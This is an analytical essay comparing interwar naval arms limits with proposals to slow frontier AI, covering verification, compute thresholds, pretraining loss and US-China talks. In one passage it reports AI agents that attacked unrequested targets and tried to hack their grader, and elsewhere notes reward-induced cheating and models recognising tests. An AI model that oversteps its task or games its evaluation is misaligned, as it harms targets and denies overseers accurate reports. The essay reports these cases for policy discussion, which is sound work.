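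Researchers disagree about how close these methods are to working. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who could question staff and examine equipment would already make a secret training run extremely difficult. This is believable for a data centre that inspectors can enter, but it does not address sites they do not know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, which proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, does not cover undeclared chips either. Scott Singer calls the science of verification "nascent," and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

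Some of that testing could start before any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported American chips are, who has them and what they are for, and suggests that the same checks could later support an AI agreement. The checks would only detect violations, so governments would still have to decide how to respond.

Inspection is also politically difficult. Mark Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and warns that each additional check may reveal valuable secrets, such as how a company trains its models. He compares this to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The United States wanted seven inspections a year because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement might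 similarly limit large data centres but exclude anything that requires inspectors to look inside.

### Research that needs few chips

Developers also improve AI by finding better methods, which are much harder to observe than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100 chips. There is no known way to find every group of chips that small. Aaron Scher, who also led the MIRI draft treaty, lists 28 ways to check limits on research, from rewards for whistleblowers to automatic review of company code, and accepts that some are not ready.

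Scher's task is less hopeless than it sounds, partly because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable models. Scher guesses that banning such research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its current level. He admits that this figure is speculative, and it would matter less if AI systems took over most of the research. Copies of an AI system are harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer legal objections.

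### Investors instead of treasuries

Governments paid for battleships and wanted to spend less, so naval limits appealed to them in 1921 and again after 1929. They have little financial reason to limit AI, because private investors pay for most of it. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) reports that the companies running the largest cloud data centres had issued more than $350 billion of bonds in 2026 by late September. Total investment must be higher, since companies also spend their own profits and shareholders' money.

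These investors expect large returns. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public and put its potential market at $30 trillion. Even 1 percent of that would be $300 billion. Investors with such hopes would regard a limit on AI as a loss, unlike a finance minister in 1921, who saw limiting battleships as a way to save money.

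Private money can run short too. Alicia García Herrero writes that lenders are charging the cloud companies more, and that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. If these problems get worse, companies may build less even without a treaty. An agreement would then be easier to sign but would restrain less, as Bruce Berkowitz suggested was true of the battleship limits.

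Competition gives the developers a different reason to want limits. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so it might welcome a rule that binds all of them. The British government was in a similar position after it cancelled three battlecruisers and the Americans kept building. But agreements among competitors can break antitrust law, and Leicht notes that some people think Trump could use it to stop the developers from coordinating.

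### American public opinion

Public demand is the condition best met in the United States. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities in both main parties chose "too fast," according to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). García Herrero cites another poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres.

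It is less clear that these people want a treaty. Many worry about electricity bills and jobs. A limit on training the most capable models would do little about either, because existing models also use electricity and replace workers. American peace groups were busy with other causes in 1926 and 1927, until the failure of the Geneva conference drew their attention to navies. An AI disaster might focus public opinion in the same way.

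American public opinion also puts pressure only on the American government. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so voters there cannot force them to take up AI as Congress forced Harding to take up naval limits. Local protests in the United States might even make an agreement harder to reach. They slow American construction but not China's, and a government that fears losing its lead may be less willing to accept further limits.

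### Amodei's call to slow down

In 1921 Hughes spoke for a government and offered to scrap its ships, whereas the best-known proposal to slow AI came from a company executive, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which might then improve faster than people could learn to control it. The second is an incident that summer in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet.

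He proposed three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace.

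Amodei proposes much less than the naval building holiday. He says that pacing does not mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He recommends laws there that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement, which would leave one of the main disputes between the two countries unsettled.

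Dave Karpf objects that the industry should not set its own pace, least of all under the company he thinks is winning the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf's objection is a good argument for government rules, but self-interest need not ruin a proposal. Harding and Hughes also had domestic reasons for their offer, and it worked because it named what the United States would give up. Amodei has offered outsiders access to his company, but a rival government would want to know how much American progress would slow and how it could verify the slowdown.

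In 1930 Hoover accepted naval limits over his admirals' objections. In 2026 the positions are partly reversed, as the heads of several AI companies ask for a slower pace and the president resists. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But Amodei notes that the White House has encouraged developers to take steps similar to the outside evaluation he describes.

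### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi included AI in their 2026 talks but had agreed on no limits as they prepared to meet in November. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that China announced a government dialogue on AI after their May summit in Beijing, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. When Amodei published his proposal in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed such calls as "fearmongering."

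Xi visited the White House later that month. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

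In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan finds that these arrangements would not slow either country or change the balance between them, and that they include no way to check or enforce compliance. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, rather than arms control. Even the weak naval treaty of 1936 went further, since it limited the size of ships.

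Commentators disagree about whether more was possible. Before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected little agreement (*AI Safety*, 2026). Campbell thought the leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks but not on a general slowdown (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). The Center for American Progress urged the leaders to discuss a slower pace (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*). After the summit, Prescott wrote that people might remember it as "a fatal blunder" (*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, 2026).

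So far the sceptics have predicted events better, but a limited first meeting does not rule out a later agreement. The naval negotiators of 1930 used some of the work from the failed Geneva conference. Regular talks about testing could likewise give the two governments a shared way to describe dangerous models, which any limit would need. That would take time, and Amodei's warning was about the next 6 to 12 months.

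### China and second place

The legal scholar Peter Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any agreement to slow AI that keeps it permanently in second place. Japan made a similar complaint about the 5:3 ratio, but the fear behind China's objection is greater. In an earlier Lawfare essay, Salib and Goldstein argued that second place could mean annihilation if the winner gained an unbeatable military advantage and a war followed.

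Whether an agreement locks China into its current rank depends on what it limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American models are at level 10, the best Chinese models are at level 8, and the agreement allows each country to improve by one level a year.

| | Rate limit only | Rate limit and a ceiling at level 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 and 8 | 10 and 8 |
| After 2 years | 12 and 10 | 12 and 10 |
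| After 4 years | 14 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| After 6 years | 16 and 14 | 12 and 12 |

An equal rate limit would keep China two levels behind for as long as it lasted, even though it sounds fair, much as the naval ratio kept Japan at 60 percent. A shared ceiling would let China catch up, as Japan's proposed "common upper limit" would have let Japan catch up at sea, but the United States would have to give up its lead. Trump would probably dislike the ceiling for the same reason Xi would dislike the rate limit.

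Salib's answer is that the United States should be ready to threaten to "throttle" trade with China to bring about a mutual deal. In 1921 the Americans could threaten to finish their battleships, but a threat to speed up AI would increase the danger that an agreement was meant to reduce. A trade threat avoids that problem, so his proposal makes some sense.

Salib's proposal has other weaknesses. China could restrict trade in return, and trade was already in dispute, since the September summit extended the two countries' truce by only two months. Economic pressure can also backfire, as the American oil embargo of 1941 did. The proposal is much less extreme, but a government that signs under pressure may later look for a way out, and its opponents at home can call the agreement a humiliation. Trade might work better as part of an exchange, with the United States easing some restrictions in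 return for limits that both countries could check. That would be closer to the Washington bargain over ships and bases, but it would conflict with Amodei's wish to keep the controls on chips.

### Civilian uses, a decisive lead and shared danger

Countries gave up very little civilian benefit when they stopped building battleships. AI is different because the same model can help doctors, write software and analyse intelligence for an army. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people would die because of a delay, which partly explains why he wants to slow progress rather than stop it. The AI industry also has many allies in each country, such as hospitals and businesses that already depend on its models. An agreement that covered only new models, and left people free to use existing ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

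A lead in AI might also last longer than a naval lead did. A navy that fell behind usually had years to respond while its rival built ships. If AI helps build better AI, a small lead might grow until nobody can catch up. Daley argues that the leading country would then have no reason to accept monitoring, because even warning its rival would weaken its advantage.

The prospect of a decisive lead makes cheating more tempting as well. In the earlier example of a treaty on aircraft, where keeping the treaty was worth 10 points, a 67 percent chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating. If secret AI development could win a lasting lead worth 1,000 points, the country would keep the treaty only if

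1,000 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 10, which means that *p* must be at least 99 percent.

No verification method available in 2026 comes with that kind of assurance.

This calculation assumes that the winner can control what it builds. A battleship posed no danger to the country that owned it, but the incidents that alarmed Amodei involved AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. If a secret project were as likely to end in a disaster, losing 1,000 points, as in a victory, gaining 1,000, its expected value would be zero, and neither country would gain by cheating. The chances of an agreement therefore depend heavily on whether both governments believe that rushed AI would endanger them too.

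Some signs suggest that the United States and China might reach an agreement. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees leaders of AI laboratories in both countries speaking more openly about safety. China's official account of the September summit said that AI "must be kept under human control." Singer thinks that Beijing rejected a slowdown partly because it suspects the United States of trying to contain its economy, and that its position may change if Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that, even without trust, the two governments could agree on shared warning signs and on enforceable brakes to apply when those signs appear. Such a deal would not fix either country's rank in advance, but each government would still need to know that the other had stopped.

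## Tonnage caps and compute thresholds as limits on a countable proxy

A cap on training compute could restrain AI for a while, as the cap on tonnage restrained battle fleets, but it would probably go out of date much faster. Aircraft took nearly twenty years to make battleship tonnage a poor measure of sea power. If developers keep improving their methods at their recent pace, a fixed compute threshold could lose most of its effect in two years.

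Treaties limit things that people can count so that a government can tell whether its plans break the rule and its rivals can check afterwards. But countries still want the power that the number stands for, so they may find ways to make a ship count for less than it should, or put their effort into weapons the treaty doesn't count. Even if everyone complies in good faith, new technology can weaken the link between the number and the power. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

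### How navies got round the tonnage limits

Standard displacement excluded fuel, and other rules left room for interpretation. The treaty allowed 3,000 tons for extra protection on existing ships. The U.S. Navy applied this allowance to each of its new carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, listing them at 33,000 tons each although they weighed about 36,000. This kept about 6,000 tons, or 4 percent of the American carrier allowance, out of the count.

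Japan designed ships around the treaties' definitions. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryujo*, that would not count against its 81,000-ton carrier limit. The 1930 treaty closed this gap while the ship was still under construction. That treaty also separated heavy cruisers from light ones by gun size. Japan had used up its heavy-cruiser tonnage, so it built the *Mogami* class as light cruisers with 6.1-inch guns and designed them to take 8-inch guns later. It fitted the larger guns in 1939 and 1940, after the limits had lapsed.

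These tricks gained a navy a few thousand tons or a few ships, which was not enough to upset the balance between fleets. Navies also shifted effort to 10,000-ton cruisers, a larger change that Hedley Bull cited as a warning. But the limit on battleships still worked, because nobody could turn those cruisers into a battle fleet.

Aircraft did the most to weaken the link between tonnage and power. A battleship's guns could reach a little over 20 miles, while by the early 1940s carrier aircraft could attack from about 200 miles away. In November 1940 some twenty British biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse* at sea. The drafters of the 1922 treaty had partly allowed for this by capping carriers, but they did not limit the planes, which improved quickly. The tonnage limits had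 expired by the time aircraft clearly surpassed guns.

### Compute thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers must report on their models, and do not ban training above them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a "systemic risk." Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. The Commission can change the threshold and can apply the same duties to a model below it.

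California's 2025 law, SB 53, covers models starting at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute. Its most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. This prevents a developer from doing what Japan did with the *Mogami* class, which was to build something that complied and upgrade it afterwards.

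New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. New York's law also uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. In November 2026 California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California does more than require reports, the choice of threshold will matter more.

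The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The last column below assumes, as before, that each H100 chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second.

| Threshold, FLOP | Who uses or proposes it | What happens above it | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s |
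|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | MIRI draft | Ban | 3 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | European Union | Notification, testing and risk reduction | 29 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California and New York | Safety plans and incident reports | 9.5 months |

Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. They also leave a margin because they expect models trained at the limit to become more capable over time. Their ban would have stopped two well-known open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

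### A limit on each run or on all the chips

The Washington treaty limited a single battleship to 35,000 tons and the whole battle fleet to 525,000 tons for Britain or America. Without the fleet limit, a rich country could have built thirty battleships of the legal size. The weak treaty of 1936 kept only the limits on individual ships, so the three countries that signed it could build as many as they could afford. A compute threshold for each training run corresponds to the limit on a single ship.

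A developer under such a threshold could train any number of models just below it. It could also use its spare chips to test new methods or generate training data, which would make the next permitted run more productive. This is why Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

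The closest equivalent to a fleet total would be a limit on chips. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so an unmonitored cluster within the limit could not realistically be used to break the ban on large training runs. The chip limit and the training ban therefore support each other, but they depend on inspectors finding the chips.

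A cap on all chips would be far more disruptive than a cap on battleships, because the chips that train models also run them for customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest limiting the share of a company's computing used for making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. This would protect existing uses, but it is weaker than limiting the amount of computing. If the company's total computing grew to 3.3 times its original size, 20 percent of the new total would equal 66 percent of the old one.

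Companies could also label research as other work, much as Japan built heavy cruisers that counted as light ones. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic reporting method is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent.

### What sixfold progress does to a threshold

Better methods weaken limits on runs and limits on chips alike. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress makes training about six times more efficient each year. If a model takes *C* FLOP today, a model of the same ability will take this much after *t* years:

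*C* / 6<sup>*t*</sup>

What took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore take 10<sup>26</sup> / 36, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, two years later.

| Years later | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 13 days |

If shipbuilding had improved at this rate, a ship of about 970 tons could have matched a 35,000-ton battleship by 1924. The last column matters because satellites cannot reliably pick out a data centre with 1,000 H100s. A project that needs a huge, visible site today might fit into an inconspicuous one within two years.

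The sixfold figure is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains multiply to 44 times in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would still take 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later, ten times the sixfold estimate.

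However, their runs used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold. They also left out reinforcement learning and methods that companies keep secret. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help little in small runs but much more in large ones. So the rate for the largest models is probably well above 1.9, even if it is not exactly six. By the same argument, a low threshold such as MIRI's may go out of date more slowly than a high one.

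### Most new Claude models used less than 10<sup>26</sup>

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10<sup>26</sup>, even without slowing its research.

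This is strong evidence that the American threshold is out of date. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a broader count would not bring these models back above the threshold. backslashN calls the news bad for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another forum member replied that the statement covers only "most" models, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California's law, which requires only one training run above the threshold. But models that helped to advance the frontier would still fall below the threshold, and a rival could advance the frontier without crossing it.

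### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy is to lower the compute threshold as methods improve. California's law provides for this in a limited way. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The definition of a frontier developer is supposed to cover companies that are "themselves at the frontier" (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). Kaplan's disclosure gives the department a good reason to recommend a lower threshold, though only the legislature can adopt it.

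Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about a hundredth of the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP used for leading models and would burden smaller companies (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). For most of the year's Claude models, the gap is less than tenfold. A revenue test like California's would also spare small companies. But Sacks's objection will get stronger, because a threshold that keeps falling will eventually cover universities and start-ups, whatever happens at the frontier.

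A ban whose threshold falls over time has a more serious problem, because the forbidden runs eventually become too small to find. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> in two years, which 16 H100s could perform in 50 days. The MIRI draft would then fail to stop unmonitored groups from training models as capable as those it forbids now. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better methods too. If such restrictions worked, the threshold would stay effective for longer, but research is much harder to monitor than chips.

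### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means a better model. Better methods reduce the loss directly, so a limit on it would not go out of date the way a compute threshold does.

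Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's own figures to measure how quickly its methods and training runs have improved. Their analysis for the evaluation group METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. That is about seven times as fast, though METR gives a range of four to ten. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing at once. If that is right, the pace may slow again. Even so, a schedule of limits based on the trend up to 2025 would have been badly wrong within a year.

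Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thinks that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. These drawbacks closely match the problems the navies had with tonnage. The connection between loss and ability is the weakest, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table shows four OpenAI models and their scores on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests of ability.

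| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Loss is also easy to game. A developer could adjust the end of pretraining so that the loss looks worse while the finished model works just as well. A limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic also warns that developers could spend the wait finding better training methods, as Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

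Kaplan fears that the shift to reinforcement learning would be dangerous, since a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's automated tests found less misbehaviour in models with stronger pretraining. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for its smallest recent model to 2.67 for its largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. The OpenAI figures are much more convincing and are enough to rule out loss as the only limit.

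Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that one company's loss cannot be compared directly with another's, because developers break text into different units and test on different data. In 1922 each navy weighed its ships differently, and the powers solved this by agreeing on standard displacement. AI developers could likewise agree on a shared set of test text, although they would have to keep it secret so nobody could train on it.

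### Measuring ability directly

Another answer is to limit what models can do directly, rather than through a proxy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it examined as over the two before. Such an index includes gains from reinforcement learning and better methods, which compute and loss don't capture. It is also harder to game, because a company that wants a low score has to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

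The main disadvantage of limits based on testing models is that developers could discover they had crossed one only after building something dangerous. Builders can calculate tonnage and compute in advance, but they can't test a model before it exists. Developers could reduce this risk by testing a model at intervals during training.

Scores are also hard to turn into a fair limit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A rise from 140 to 150 may be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 170 to 180. An agreement that let two countries improve by the same number of points a year might therefore favour one of them, and neither could prove it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the abilities most relevant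 to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to test.

Kaplan proposes that developers keep loss as an early warning and add ability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI carries out. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports the share of the company's research that AI leads, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A developer would find it hard to game all these measures at once. But they require more judgment than a tonnage table, so two governments that distrust each other would have more to argue about.

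### How quickly each measure aged

| Measure | Introduced as a limit or threshold | Evidence that it had weakened | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship tonnage | 1922 | Aircraft disabled or sank modern battleships in 1940 and 1941 | 18 to 19 years |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2023 | Most Claude models released in 2026 used less | 3 years |
| Pretraining loss | Proposed in November 2026 | o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 in 2025 despite a higher loss | The evidence came first |

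President Joe Biden introduced the compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in an executive order of October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. The comparison with tonnage is rough, partly because people can notice sooner when compute has become a weaker measure. Admirals argued about aircraft throughout the 1920s and only a war could settle the matter, whereas AI developers can compare models within days.

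The difference in speed affects how often a treaty's limits need revising. The Washington treaty provided for a conference on new technology after eight years, which was reasonable for ships that took three years to build and served for twenty. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.7 million in eight years. Even a threshold that officials reset every year would be six times too high just before each reset.

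An AI treaty would therefore need a way to change its limits without a new round of negotiations, and the MIRI draft allows for changes after the treaty takes effect. In 1922, however, it helped that each naval power could read in the treaty exactly which ships it would lose and how many its rivals would keep. A government that let an international body lower its compute limit would be agreeing to losses it could not calculate.
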